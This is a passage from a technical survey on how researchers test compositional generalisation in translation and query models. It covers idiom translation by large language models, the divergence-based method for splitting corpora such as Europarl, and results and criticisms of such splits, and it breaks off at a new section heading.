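The English–Dutch models were small and learned only from translated sentences. Large language models learn from far more text and handle idioms better. They also seem to process idioms more flexibly than by replacing a literal translation with a memorised one. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) traces how pretrained Transformers interpret idioms. Early parts of the network retrieve the figurative meaning and suppress the literal one, but a separate route keeps the literal meaning available in case the context requires it.

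Literal translation has not disappeared, however. R'baiti et al. (2026), in *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija*, examined 100 of GPT-4.1's English translations of figurative expressions in Moroccan Arabic, and marked 43 as too literal and only seven as shifting the meaning. This fits the earlier finding that models trained on less data produce more literal translations, since there is much less text in Moroccan Arabic than in English. Zaitova, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *It's Not a Walk in the Park!*, found that systems translating directly from German or Russian speech often resorted to literal translations of idioms, while language models and systems that translate text did better.

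Other idiom errors have little to do with overgeneralisation. In *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation*, Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025) had native Chinese speakers judge 900 English translations by nine systems. The best system, GPT-4, made errors in 28% of cases, mostly by getting the meaning wrong or translating only part of the idiom. Yang and colleagues sampled rare idioms as heavily as common ones, so the error rate in everyday text is probably lower.

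In *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation*, Liu, Ghosh and Jiang (2025) compared expressions that depart from local composition to different degrees. "Spill the beans" means something unrelated to its words, while "figure out" and "give a speech" are partly compositional. The researchers scored translations from English into four languages with xCOMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.1 scored 0.11 lower on sentences with verbal idioms than on sentences without such expressions, but the two partly compositional types made no difference on average. The gap for idioms ranged from 0.02 in German to 0.22 in Czech. The study used only 100 English sentences of each type.

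Some of that gap may come from xCOMET. Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026), in *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation*, tested 21 automatic scorers, including xCOMET, on literal and idiomatic translations of the same sentences. For "when pigs fly", for example, the literal French version has flying pigs, while the idiomatic one has hens with teeth. Most scorers gave the literal translations higher marks, and only three consistently favoured the idiomatic ones. xCOMET was not one of those three, so it may have marked GPT-5.1 down for translating idioms well.

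Human ratings support Liu and colleagues' general finding, though not the size of the gap for GPT-5.1. In translation competitions from 2017 to 2024, judges tended to rate the leading systems lower on sentences with these verbal expressions, while human translators did about equally well with and without them. In *Beyond Literal Mapping*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared automatic scores with 7,530 human ones and found that translation quality is hard to measure automatically for non-literal language in general. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, so its results probably understate what the best current models can do.

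### How a defender of generated tests could reply

The best reply comes from *Compositionality decomposed*, an earlier paper by Hupkes and colleagues, who include all three researchers from the English–Dutch study. They explain that they chose artificial data because a model trained on natural text may pass a test from memory, or fail it because the text held too little evidence for the rule.

Both problems affect the English–Dutch study. Consistency may have risen with more data because the models composed better, or because they had memorised more phrases. The natural test sentences came from the same archive as the training data, so some may have appeared in both. The study shows how consistently a model translates, but it does not establish that the model can handle combinations absent from its training data.

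A defender of artificial data can also point out that it can contain exceptions. Hupkes and colleagues generated a language of instructions for editing strings of letters, in which "repeat A B C" yields A B C A B C. They gave four pairs of instructions a special meaning when the two instructions in a pair occurred together. Like the translation models, the networks first applied the general rule to the exceptions and then learned them. Hupkes and colleagues report that, at the peak of this overgeneralisation, the Transformer applied the rule to 88% of the exceptions. They could also vary how common the exceptions were, and found that the networks overgeneralised when exceptions made up less than 0.5% of an instruction's occurrences but hardly did so at 0.5%. The networks struggled to learn the rarest exceptions at all.

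The same artificial language also provides evidence about local processing. The Transformer got 92% of ordinary test items right, but when the researchers made it work through an instruction one step at a time, its answer matched its usual answer only 54% of the time. This language has no ambiguous words, so the network did not need context. Some of the mismatch arose because the intermediate strings were longer than those the networks were trained on, but the result still suggests that the ambiguity of natural language is not the only reason networks fail to process phrases locally.

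The reply shows that researchers can study exceptions without natural text. But they then have to decide how common the exceptions are and which contexts signal them, and the networks behaved differently depending on how common the exceptions were. Only real text can supply realistic frequencies and contexts. To distinguish composition from memorisation on real text, researchers also have to control which combinations a model sees in training.

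## How an algorithm splits a corpus

Researchers can use an algorithm to split an existing corpus and so control which combinations a model sees in training, without writing any sentences. The usual method is distribution-based compositionality assessment (DBCA), which Keysers and colleagues developed for CFQ.

Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2023) adapted DBCA to real text in two papers. *On Using Distribution-Based Compositionality Assessment to Evaluate Compositional Generalisation in Machine Translation* splits Europarl, a corpus of translated European Parliament proceedings, by the grammatical relations between words. *Evaluating Morphological Generalisation in Machine Translation by Distribution-Based Compositionality Assessment* splits a Finnish–English corpus by word forms.

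The code for both experiments, *Distribution-based compositionality assessment of natural language corpora*, follows five steps. A program tags or parses every sentence. The researchers define the atoms and compounds, and the program counts how often each one occurs in each sentence. A second program uses these counts to assign sentences to the training or test set. The researchers then train models on splits with different compound divergences and compare the scores.

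The algorithm looks for a split with high compound divergence and atom divergence near zero. Keysers and colleagues keep atom divergence low so that the test measures only the effect of new combinations. If the test set were full of words that are rare in training, the model might score low only because it had not learned those words.

### The divergence formula

Atom divergence and compound divergence both come from the Chernoff coefficient, a measure of how similar two frequency distributions are. The program first turns counts into shares. If the training part contains 1,000 atoms in total and 20 of them are "river", the share of "river" in training is 0.02. Let p_k be the share of item k in training and q_k its share in the test. The coefficient is then:

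`C_α = Σ_k p_k^α × q_k^(1−α)`

The sum runs over all atoms or over all compounds, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The coefficient is 1 if every item has the same share in both parts, and 0 if no item occurs in both. Divergence is 1 minus the coefficient.

The exponent α sets how much a difference in shares matters. For atoms, Keysers and colleagues use α = 0.5, which treats training and test alike and penalises unequal shares heavily. For compounds they use α = 0.1, because they care more about whether a compound occurs in training at all than about whether its shares in training and test match. The table shows how much an item with a 0.4 share of the test set adds to the coefficient.

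| Share in training | Share in test | Contribution at α = 0.5 | Contribution at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

At α = 0.1, a compound that is 400 times rarer in training than in the test set still contributes more than half as much to the measured similarity between the two sets as a compound equally common in both. Making test compounds rare in training therefore raises compound divergence only moderately. To bring divergence close to 1, the algorithm has to keep test compounds out of training.

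### A worked example

The film questions from CFQ's introduction show how the formula works. The training set is "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test set is "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" Suppose the atoms are "who", "did Christopher Nolan", "direct", "produce", "Inception" and "Goldfinger", ignoring verb tense. Each occurs once in training and once in the test, so its share is 1/6 in both. An item with the same share in both sets adds that share to the coefficient, whatever α is, so the coefficient is 6 × 1/6 = 1 and atom divergence is 0.

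Now suppose any two atoms in the same question form a compound. Each question has three such pairs, so each part has six compounds.

| Training compounds | Test compounds | Same? |
|---|---|---|
| who + direct | who + produce | no |
| direct + Inception | produce + Inception | no |
| who + Inception | who + Inception | yes |
| did Christopher Nolan + produce | did Christopher Nolan + direct | no |
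| produce + Goldfinger | direct + Goldfinger | no |
| did Christopher Nolan + Goldfinger | did Christopher Nolan + Goldfinger | yes |

The two shared compounds contribute 1/6 each and the others contribute nothing. The coefficient is 1/3, so compound divergence is 2/3.

This result depends on what counts as a compound. "Who" and "Inception" are related only through the verb. If a compound had to consist of a verb and its subject or object, the two parts would share no compounds, and the same four questions would have a compound divergence of 1.

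Atom divergence can also rise when nothing is removed from the training data. If we add "Who edited Inception?" to the training set, the set still contains every test atom, but the atoms' shares change and atom divergence rises from 0 to 0.07. In the SCAN variants where Moisio and colleagues found that accuracy rose with compound divergence, atom divergence rose too, so higher atom divergence does not always make a test harder.

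### Weighting the compounds

In CFQ, a compound can combine several rules, so large compounds contain smaller ones. If a small compound nearly always occurs inside the same larger one, counting both amounts to counting one thing twice. Keysers and colleagues therefore weight each compound by 1 minus the proportion of its occurrences that fall inside the larger compound that most often contains it. The weight is 0 for a compound that only occurs inside one larger compound, and near 1 for one that occurs in many different contexts. Because CFQ has too many compounds to track, they keep only those with the highest total weight.

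A simpler version is enough for real text, because the compounds in both adapted studies have only two levels. For Europarl, the larger compound consists of a head word, a dependent word and the relation between them. In "workable solution", for example, "solution" is the head and "workable" depends on it as an adjective. The smaller compound is the dependent word and the relation without the head. If "workable" modified a noun ten times in the corpus, and the noun was "solution" eight times, the smaller compound would get a weight of 1 − 8/10 = 0.2. Moisio and colleagues exclude compounds with a weight below 0.5 from the count.

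In the Finnish study, the atoms are dictionary forms and grammatical tags such as "plural", and each compound is a word form. A split might put "cat" and "dogs" in the training set, and "cats" and "dog" in the test set. Here the weights apply to combinations of tags. One rare combination occurs 84% of the time with a single verb, "saada" (to get), in the form "saatavilla" (available), so its weight is 0.16. Moisio and colleagues exclude it because it falls below their cut-off of 0.33.

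The weighting probably also keeps some idioms out of the count. If "bucket", when used as an object, were mostly the object of "kick", that use would get a low weight. But the idiom would still be in the text, and a model would have to translate it.

### Assigning the sentences

There are more than 10³⁰ ways to divide just 100 sentences into two parts, so no program can check them all. DBCA uses a greedy algorithm, which adds one sentence at a time and always picks the one that looks best at that point. For the Europarl splits, Moisio and colleagues score each possible addition as follows:

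`score = −|c − D_C| − D_A`

Here D_C is the compound divergence after the addition, D_A is the atom divergence, and c is the target compound divergence. The highest possible score is 0, which requires D_C to equal c and D_A to equal 0.

The Finnish study gives the algorithm in full. The algorithm starts with one random sentence in the training set. At each step it adds one sentence to either the training set or the test set, choosing the sentence and the set that give the best score. However, if the training set has become too small or too large relative to the test set, the next sentence goes to whichever set corrects the imbalance. Trying every remaining sentence at every step would take too long, so the algorithm tries only a sample of, say, 1,000.

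The film questions illustrate one step. Suppose that c is 1, the training set already contains both of its questions, and the test set contains only "Who produced Inception?" The algorithm can add either "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" or "Who directed Goldfinger?" to the test set. Either would bring compound divergence to 2/3. The first would also make the atoms match exactly, for a score of −0.33. The second would leave "did Christopher Nolan" out of the test set and include "who" twice, which gives an atom divergence of 0.10 and a score of −0.43. The algorithm picks the first.

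A greedy algorithm can make an early choice that rules out a better split later. To reduce this risk, Keysers and colleagues let their algorithm, at certain steps, remove examples it has already added. It also makes some choices at random, including the first example, so repeated runs produce different splits with almost the same divergences. Researchers usually make at least three splits, which is sensible given how much scores varied across CFQ's three maximum-divergence splits.

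The algorithm can leave some of the corpus unused. Keysers and colleagues used about half of CFQ, after informal trials suggested that this gave a good balance between high compound divergence and a large training set. The maximum-divergence splits of Europarl contain about 220,000 of the 300,000 sentences. The unused sentences are presumably ones that would have fitted badly in either part, so a split corpus may not fully represent the original.

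The score also depends only on the two divergences. In the Finnish splits, training sentences averaged about 8.7 words and test sentences between 11.4 and 13.7. Moisio and colleagues had not intended this and could not explain it. The gap was larger in the splits with low compound divergence, so it cannot account for any drop in performance on the high-divergence ones. In Europarl, training sentences were slightly longer than test sentences, at about 19 words compared with 17. Anyone who uses the method has to check for such side effects after splitting the corpus.

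### Atoms and compounds in real text

CFQ's generator recorded the rules that serve as its atoms. Parliamentary speeches come with no such record, so researchers need a parser, a program that works out the grammatical relations between the words in a sentence. For the Europarl study, Moisio and colleagues removed duplicates and sentences of more than 30 words, took a random sample of 300,000 English sentences and parsed them. The atoms are the dictionary forms of the words and the names of the relations. In "This seems to me to be a workable solution", one compound links "workable" to "solution" as its adjective, and another links "solution" to "seem" as its complement.

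These atoms are less reliable units than CFQ's rules, which behave the same way wherever they apply. The dictionary form "date" is a single atom whether it means a fruit or a day. A split could therefore put every sentence about the fruit in the test set while atom divergence stayed near 0. A model that mistranslated those sentences would be doing so because it lacked a word sense, not because it failed to combine familiar parts. Parsers also sometimes attach a word to the wrong head, which creates a compound that the sentence does not contain.

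Some data come with labels from human annotators, which removes the need for a parser. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) applies DBCA to a collection of kitchen videos labelled with 97 verb classes and 300 noun classes. These classes serve as the atoms, and the algorithm runs until atom divergence is below 0.02 and compound divergence is above 0.6.

Ordinary text also differs from CFQ in that a few words are extremely common and most are rare. A word that occurs only once must be missing from one of the two parts, so with many such words, atom divergence cannot get close to 0.

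Moisio and colleagues therefore count only the Europarl dictionary forms that occur at least ten times. They also leave out the 200 most common forms, from "the" (387,000 occurrences) to "then" (3,576), because the algorithm would need too much memory to track everything. About 8,000 of the corpus's roughly 34,000 dictionary forms remain in the count, along with 400,000 compounds. The excluded words stay in the sentences, but the algorithm ignores them.

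With these exclusions, the algorithm reached an atom divergence of 0.001 to 0.002 and a compound divergence of exactly 1, so no counted compound occurs in both parts. Even so, a test sentence can contain many familiar combinations, such as "the" with a common noun, because the algorithm does not count them. Moisio and colleagues acknowledge this and say they could not assess how their choice of words affected the results.

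Researchers have also dealt with the uneven vocabulary in other ways. In the Finnish study, Moisio and colleagues ranked the dictionary forms by frequency and took a sample at every thousandth rank, with about 40,000 occurrences in each. The count included both common and rare words, but only a fraction of the vocabulary. For a translation test called CoGnition, Li and others reduced the vocabulary to about 1,700 dictionary forms by removing rare words and many ambiguous ones. That makes the frequencies easier to control but removes some of the variety that is the reason for using real text.

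Each Europarl compound links only two words, so the algorithm does not control whether a test sentence contains an unfamiliar arrangement of clauses. Moisio and colleagues chose pairs mainly for convenience, because larger compounds would be far more numerous and make the split slower to compute.

### Taking compounds from the target query

In *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020) avoided parsing the text. They used two collections of questions written by people: GeoQuery, about US geography, and Spider, about a range of databases. Each question comes with a correct query in a formal language, and they defined atoms and compounds only in the queries. In GeoQuery, `longest` and `river` are atoms and `longest(river)` is a compound. The brackets make the structure explicit, so parsing errors can't arise, and the wording of the questions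 doesn't affect the count.

Their condition on atoms is looser than that of Keysers and colleagues. Each atom in the test part has to occur at least once in training, but its frequency in the two parts need not match. Their algorithm, which is also different, starts from a random split and swaps examples between the two parts until the training part contains every atom. It then swaps pairs of examples to raise compound divergence without breaking the condition on atoms, and stops when it can find no more such pairs.

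The looser condition makes the scores harder to interpret. Shaw and colleagues tested T5, a pretrained Transformer, on the GeoQuery split. In 53% of its errors, the correct query contained an atom that occurred in only one training example. T5 may have made some of these errors because it failed to learn the atom from a single example, which is the kind of explanation that matching atom frequencies is meant to rule out.

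This approach works only if the output is in a formal language. In translation, the source and the target are both ordinary text, so at least one of them needs a parser. Moisio and colleagues count compounds only in the English source sentences, so they control which combinations the model reads but not which it writes. They assume that new combinations in English usually lead to new structures in the translation.

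### Comparing divergence values

The same compound divergence can mean very different things in different data sets. The table compares random splits with the highest-divergence splits. The random split of Europarl has 200,000 training and 30,000 test sentences.

| Data set | Compounds | Random split | Maximum-divergence split |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFQ | combinations of generation rules | 0.00 | 0.69–0.71 |
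| GeoQuery | neighbouring symbols in the query | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Spider | linked parts of the database query | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Europarl | two words and their relation | 0.52 | 1.00 |

A compound divergence of 0.5 would be demanding for a split of CFQ, but a random split of Europarl produces about that much. This is probably because most of Europarl's 400,000 compounds are rare, so many of them end up in only one part by chance. Common compounds lower divergence. If a compound occurs in a large share of the queries, the algorithm can hardly keep it out of training, and at α = 0.1 even a few training examples keep divergence low. This may be why Keysers and colleagues could not get above about 0.7 on CFQ, and why the values for GeoQuery and Spider are so low.

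A random split of Europarl is also a poor baseline, because its atom divergence is 0.13 and it would therefore differ from the maximum-divergence split in atom divergence as well as compound divergence. Moisio and colleagues therefore also ran the algorithm with a low target for compound divergence. The resulting splits have a compound divergence of 0.10 and an atom divergence of 0.01, so they differ from the maximum-divergence splits almost entirely in compound divergence.

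Other ways of making a test unfamiliar can give quite different divergences. When Keysers and colleagues kept whole query patterns out of CFQ's training data, compound divergence was only 0.008, because the new patterns consisted of familiar compounds. For ReaCT, a German–English test, Zheng and Lapata selected sentences that, relative to their length, take many short word sequences from the training data to piece together. Measured as in the Europarl study, ReaCT has a high compound divergence of 0.90, but its atom divergence is 0.32, probably partly because its test sentences come from a different corpus than its training sentences.

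In their 2026 paper, Moisio and colleagues are more critical of the method they used in 2023. They point out that DBCA examines only the inputs or only the outputs, so it does not measure whether the relation between them is compositional. They also conclude that compound divergence is too vague to be a general measure of how compositional a split is. This criticism is convincing when the measure is used to compare different data sets, or training sets that differ in variety. The measure is more informative when researchers split one corpus in several ways, keeping the same definitions and similar atom frequencies, because a higher value then means that the training set contains fewer of the combinations counted in the test set.

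## What splits of real corpora have shown

Researchers have trained models on split corpora for translation, database queries and video. In each case, models scored lower on a test set with more new combinations than on an ordinary test set. The drops range from about 4% to more than two thirds, but the studies differ in how well they rule out other causes.

### Translating Europarl

Moisio and colleagues split their 300,000 Europarl sentences in three ways: at random, with compound divergence as low as possible (0.10), and with compound divergence as high as possible (1.00). They made three splits of each kind from different random starting points, and trained models to translate from English into German, French, Greek and Finnish. Each model was a Transformer with about 60 million parameters that learned only from the roughly 200,000 sentence pairs in its training set.

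The table gives average scores on chrF2++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words and word pairs.

| Target language | Minimum divergence | Maximum divergence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 54.23 | 50.12 | 0.92 |
| French | 60.11 | 57.13 | 0.95 |
| Greek | 57.05 | 53.77 | 0.94 |
| Finnish | 50.48 | 48.30 | 0.96 |

For all four languages, scores on the random splits fell between those on the minimum- and maximum-divergence splits. The random splits had a higher atom divergence than the maximum-divergence splits, so if only the words mattered, the maximum-divergence test should have been easier than the random one.

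Moisio and colleagues propose the ratio in the last column as a generalisation score for comparing translation systems, meant to separate the ability to handle new combinations from overall translation quality. They recommend reporting the absolute scores too, which is wise, since a system could improve its ratio by getting worse at familiar combinations. They tested only one kind of model, so their results do not show whether the ratio distinguishes better systems from worse ones.

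The German model's ratio of 0.92 does not mean that it translated 92% of the new combinations correctly. Even a poor translation shares many short character sequences with the reference, so chrF2++ is rarely near zero, and much of each test sentence was not new.

### How new the Europarl test sentences are

The maximum-divergence test set has a compound divergence of 1, but many of its word pairs also appear in the training set, because the algorithm ignores pairs that include a very common or very rare word. In "We shall now hear Mr Wurtz speaking against this request", it can keep the pair "hear" and "speaking" out of the training set, but it ignores "this request" because "this" is too common. The 200 common dictionary forms it ignores probably account for about half of all the words in the corpus.

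The score therefore averages over whole sentences in which only some of the pairs are sure to be new. A model could mistranslate many of those pairs and still lose only a few points. In their study of Finnish word forms, Moisio and colleagues suggest matching each source word to its counterpart in the translation and scoring only the parts that correspond to new items, but they did not do this in either study.

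The random splits also contain many new pairs because most word pairs in Europarl are rare. In CFQ, by contrast, combinations of rules recur often enough that a random split spreads them evenly. A smaller test set makes the mismatch between training and test sets worse, because a rare pair is either missing from the test set or makes up far too large a share of it. The compound divergence of a random Europarl split therefore rises from 0.52 with 30,000 test sentences to 0.55 with 10,000 and 0.60 with 3,000.

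So a translation model that does well on a random split of real text has already handled many pairs of words it never saw together, whereas SCAN's random split requires little of this. The minimum-divergence test has a compound divergence far below what chance would produce, which makes it unusually familiar. The ratios compare this test with an unusually unfamiliar one, so they overstate the loss from an ordinary test to a hard one.

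### Does the Europarl test measure composition?

Moisio and colleagues say they have not conclusively shown that greater divergence causes the lower scores on the maximum-divergence splits. The only alternative explanation they checked was sentence length. Test sentences averaged 17.6 words in the minimum-divergence splits and 17.3 in the maximum-divergence splits, so longer sentences cannot explain the lower scores.

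Another possibility is that the sentences in the maximum-divergence test are harder in themselves. To give each pair the same share of training and test in the minimum-divergence split, the algorithm probably has to favour sentences made of common pairs, such as the set phrases of parliamentary procedure. These would be easy for any model, whatever its training data. Training a model on another corpus and scoring it on both tests would be a simple check. If it also did worse on the maximum-divergence sentences, part of the drop would be unrelated to which pairs were missing from training. Moisio and colleagues do not report such a check.

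Part of the drop may also come from word senses missing from training, since the algorithm treats all senses of a word as one atom. The two training sets may differ in variety too, which Moisio and colleagues later found can matter a great deal with SCAN and COGS.

How they chose the models is a smaller problem. They scored each model on the test set at six points during training and reported the best result, instead of using a separate validation set to decide when to stop, as researchers normally do. This makes the absolute scores slightly too high. It is unlikely to have produced a consistent gap of two to four points, because they used the same procedure for every split and each test set had more than 20,000 sentences. But it would be a concern when using the ratio to choose between two systems that differ by only 0.01.

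The Europarl results are good evidence that translation gets harder when an algorithm removes familiar pairs, but weaker evidence of how much of that difficulty comes from a failure to compose.

### New word forms in Finnish

The Finnish study has a better control, and it compares different models. Finnish uses endings for much of what English expresses with separate words. For example, "tunturi" (mountain) becomes "tunturien" (of mountains) or "tunturilla" (on a mountain). The maximum-divergence split holds some of these forms out of training. Moisio and colleagues took a million Finnish–English sentence pairs, tracked about 69,000 word forms, and trained Transformers to translate from Finnish into English.

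One study tested whether cutting Finnish words into smaller pieces helps translation models handle new word forms. These models read text as a sequence of units from a fixed vocabulary, which a program builds by repeatedly merging characters that often occur together. With a vocabulary of 500 units, most words break into short pieces, while with 18,000, many common forms are a single unit. A model that reads short pieces should handle a new form better because it is more likely to recognise the stem and the ending separately.

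Moisio and colleagues compared two pairs of vocabulary sizes on eight splits with different random starting points. The table gives chrF2++ scores for the eight test sets combined.

| Finnish vocabulary | Minimum divergence | Maximum divergence | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 units | 51.20 | 49.33 | 1.87 |
| 18,000 units | 51.29 | 49.04 | 2.25 |
| 1,000 units | 51.78 | 49.79 | 1.99 |
| 6,000 units | 51.83 | 49.67 | 2.16 |

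In both comparisons, the larger vocabulary was slightly better when the word forms were familiar, and the smaller one was slightly better when they were new. The theory predicts this, so it is some evidence that the split measures what it should. However, the differences are tiny, and they are statistically significant because the combined test sets contain 400,000 to 500,000 sentences. In at least one of the eight splits, the larger vocabulary lost slightly less than the smaller one, so comparing two systems on a single split could easily give the wrong answer.

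Moisio and colleagues also tested some of the models on a separate set of sentences, not used in the splitting, to check whether the high-divergence training sets were worse in general. Models from the high-divergence splits did not show a similar drop on these sentences, so their training data were worse only for the test sets that the algorithm had built to go with them. The high-divergence test sentences may still have been harder in themselves, and checking this would require testing a single model on both the low- and high-divergence test sets.

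The test sets may differ in difficulty. With a vocabulary of 3,000 units, BLEU fell from 28.1 at a compound divergence of 0 to 25.7 at 0.75, then rose to 25.9 at 1. The same models' chrF2++ scores fell throughout. Each level of divergence has its own test sentences, so some irregularity is to be expected, and small differences between neighbouring levels should not be taken seriously.

### Database queries

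The drops are much larger when the output is a formal query. Shaw and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on several splits of GeoQuery and Spider. Besides the maximum-divergence split, they used a template split, in which no query pattern occurs in both training and test, and a length split, in which the test examples are longer than the training examples. GeoQuery has 880 questions, and each of these splits puts about half of them in training. The Spider splits have about 3,280 training and 1,100 test questions. The table gives the percentage of correct queries for versions of T5 with 220 million and 3 billion parameters. The ordinary split is the standard one for GeoQuery and a random one for Spider.

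| Split | GeoQuery, 220M | GeoQuery, 3B | Spider, 220M | Spider, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9 | 93.2 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| Template | 87.0 | 83.1 | 59.3 | 64.8 |
| Length | 39.1 | 36.8 | 49.0 | 56.7 |
| Maximum divergence | 54.3 | 51.6 | 60.9 | 69.6 |

The smaller T5 lost almost 39 points on GeoQuery and 21 on Spider, even though compound divergence was below 0.2. These losses do not show that models compose better when they translate than when they write queries, because exact match is a much harsher score than chrF2++ and the GeoQuery models had only 440 training examples.

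Some of T5's errors are clear failures to compose. For "how many states are next to major rivers", the correct query has the symbol `major` followed by `river`. T5 had never seen this sequence in training, but it had seen `major` followed by `intersection` 28 times, and it wrote `intersection`. In 26% of the errors on this split, T5's first mistake came where the correct query continued with a three-symbol sequence absent from training. Shaw and colleagues suggest that T5 had learned too closely which symbols tend to follow one another, an explanation that could not be reached from corpus-wide translation scores.

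The table also shows that compound divergence predicts difficulty poorly across different kinds of split. On Spider, the template split has a divergence of only 0.08 but was slightly harder than the maximum-divergence split. One reason is that 30% of the template split's test questions contain an atom absent from training. The smaller T5 got 54% of these right, compared with 62% of the others. The length splits were the hardest for this model, because T5 rarely produced queries much longer than those it had trained on.

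A larger model helped on every Spider split but hurt on the three difficult GeoQuery splits. Shaw and colleagues also built a system that learns explicit grammar rules from the training examples. On the maximum-divergence split of GeoQuery, it produced a query for 44% of the questions, and 94% of those queries were correct. Using T5 for the remaining questions raised overall accuracy from 54.3% to 56.6%. On Spider, the grammar covered fewer than 1% of the questions in the maximum-divergence test, mainly because SQL often spreads the meaning of one English phrase over several parts of the query.

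Researchers still use this kind of split. *Reinforcing Compositional Retrieval* (2025) tests models on the standard, template and maximum-divergence splits of GeoQuery and reports each result separately. This is better than averaging them because the scores in the table vary so much.

### Choosing test sentences from another corpus

In a Europarl split, an algorithm divides one corpus into training and test sets. Zheng and Lapata (2022), in *Real-World Compositional Generalization with Disentangled Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, object that the combinations held out this way may not be the ones that come up in actual use. For their German–English test, ReaCT, they left the training corpus unchanged and took test sentences with new combinations from another corpus. The training corpus is IWSLT 2014, which has about 160,000 translated sentences from TED talks, and the test sentences come from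 WMT 2014, a much larger and more varied collection.

They first discarded every WMT sentence containing a word that occurred fewer than three times in training, which left about 1.3 million sentences. They then calculated each sentence's compositional degree, which is the smallest number of pieces needed to assemble it, divided by its length. A piece is any sequence of words that occurs more than three times in the training corpus, and length counts both words and punctuation marks. "But what can we do about this?" needs two pieces, "but" and the rest, and has a length of eight, so its degree is 2/8, or 0.25. "You have disabled your javascript!" needs five pieces and has a length of six, so its degree is 0.83.

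Zheng and Lapata kept the 60,000 sentences with the highest degree and had them translated by ten Transformers, which were trained on the same data from different random starting points. Sentences that caused more disagreement among the models were presumably harder. The 2,000 sentences with the most disagreement were barely legible, so they discarded those and drew 3,000 at random from the next 18,000.

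ReaCT is more varied than COGS, with 19,315 two-word sequences that never occur in training in its 3,000 sentences, compared with 6,097 in the 21,000 test sentences of COGS. It is also hard for current models. A Transformer scored 36.0 BLEU on ordinary IWSLT test sentences but 11.4 on ReaCT. Zheng and Lapata's specialised model, which repeatedly re-reads the source sentence as it translates, scored 36.0 on IWSLT and 12.3 on ReaCT.

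Most of that 25-point drop cannot confidently be attributed to composition. The test differs from the TED talks used for training in subject and style as well as in its combinations. TED talks rarely mention disabled javascript, for example. Zheng and Lapata acknowledge that they screened out unfamiliar words but not unfamiliar senses of familiar words. They also chose sentences on which the models disagreed. They left out "Please report all changes here", which has the same compositional degree as the javascript sentence, because the models agreed on how to translate it. New combinations that were easy for the models were therefore less likely to be included, which biases the test towards low scores for similar models.

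A comparison within the WMT sentences is more convincing. Zheng and Lapata ran their model and the Transformer on all 1.3 million of them and grouped the results by compositional degree. The two models did about equally well on most of the less compositional sentences, and the lead of Zheng and Lapata's model grew as the degree rose. The sentences all come from the same collection, and nobody had selected them for difficulty. This suggests that compositional degree captures something that affects how well models translate, although the comparison does not show how large the effect is for either model alone.

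### Predicting actions in kitchen videos

*Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* applies the method to video and sound as well as text. Its data set, CompAct, consists of short sequences of clips from videos of people working in their kitchens, with sound and a written description of each action. A model receives three clips and must predict the description of the fourth. The split keeps certain pairs of verb and object out of training, so a model might see people cutting onions and washing celery, but never cutting celery. There are 4,407 training sequences and 2,175 test sequences.

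The table shows how often each model's prediction matched the description exactly, on this split and on a random split of the same video collection.

| Model | Input | Random split | Compositional split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained from scratch | text | 9.0% | 2.9% |
| Decoder using ImageBind features | text, images, sound | 22.6% | 9.5% |
| IDEFICS, prompted | text, images | 17.4% | 5.8% |
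| LLaMA2, prompted | text | 12.1% | 5.4% |

Every model in the table lost more than half its score. The study attributes this to the difficulty of handling new combinations, but two details make that explanation hard to accept.

 

IDEFICS and LLaMA2 were not trained on either split. They had only five examples in the prompt, yet their scores fell about as steeply as those of the trained models. Combinations missing from the training set can hardly explain this drop. More likely, the compositional test contains actions that are harder for any model to predict. This comparison, which runs the same model on both tests, is close to the check that the translation studies lack.

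On the compositional split, the models also got worse at predicting the verb alone. The text-only Transformer named the right verb in 20.3% of cases on the random split and 13.4% on the compositional split. For objects, the best trained model scored 45% on the compositional split, below the 57% scored by a rule that repeats the most recently mentioned object.

Part of the difficulty in CompAct comes from the task itself. The model has to predict what someone will do next, and the first three clips do not determine the answer, whereas in translation the source sentence contains everything the model has to express. If nobody in the training videos ever cuts celery, a more common action is a reasonable prediction, even for a model that could interpret "cut the celery" correctly.

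### Criticism of non-random splits

Some researchers question whether clever splitting of a single corpus can replace new data. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) tested models on seven language tasks, such as labelling parts of speech and sorting news headlines. They compared random splits, splits that reserve the longest sentences for the test, and adversarial splits, which make the test sentences as unlike the training sentences as possible. They then tested the models on new samples of the same kind of text, such as articles from a different news source.

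Random splits usually overestimated performance on new samples. When detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, a model made 81% fewer errors than random guessing on a random split, 71% fewer on an adversarial split and only 45% fewer on new text. Adversarial splits came closest to the results on new samples overall, but they still overestimated performance in four of the seven tasks. Søgaard and colleagues therefore recommend several independent test sets, with non-random splits as the next best option.

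The choice of test can also change which system looks better. In one study, removing one component from a part-of-speech tagger lowered its score on random splits but raised it slightly on new text.

This criticism applies to Europarl and the Finnish corpus if the goal is to know how well a translation system will work in practice. Even the maximum-divergence test sentences come from the same source as the training data, so a model might do worse on new text. But a compositional split is meant to find out why a model fails. New text brings new subjects, styles and word senses along with new combinations, and ReaCT shows how hard it is to separate their effects afterwards.

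Scores on a non-random split also depend on the algorithm that made the split. *Splytters* (2026) describes a software library with 31 ways of splitting a data set. In its demonstration, one standard type of classifier, trained to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points, scores 98% on a random split of the data and between 59% and 91% on five adversarial splits of the same data. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of how researchers test language models, concludes that there is no one right way to split data and that the choice should depend on the purpose of the test.

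## Writing test sentences by hand, and how the costs compare

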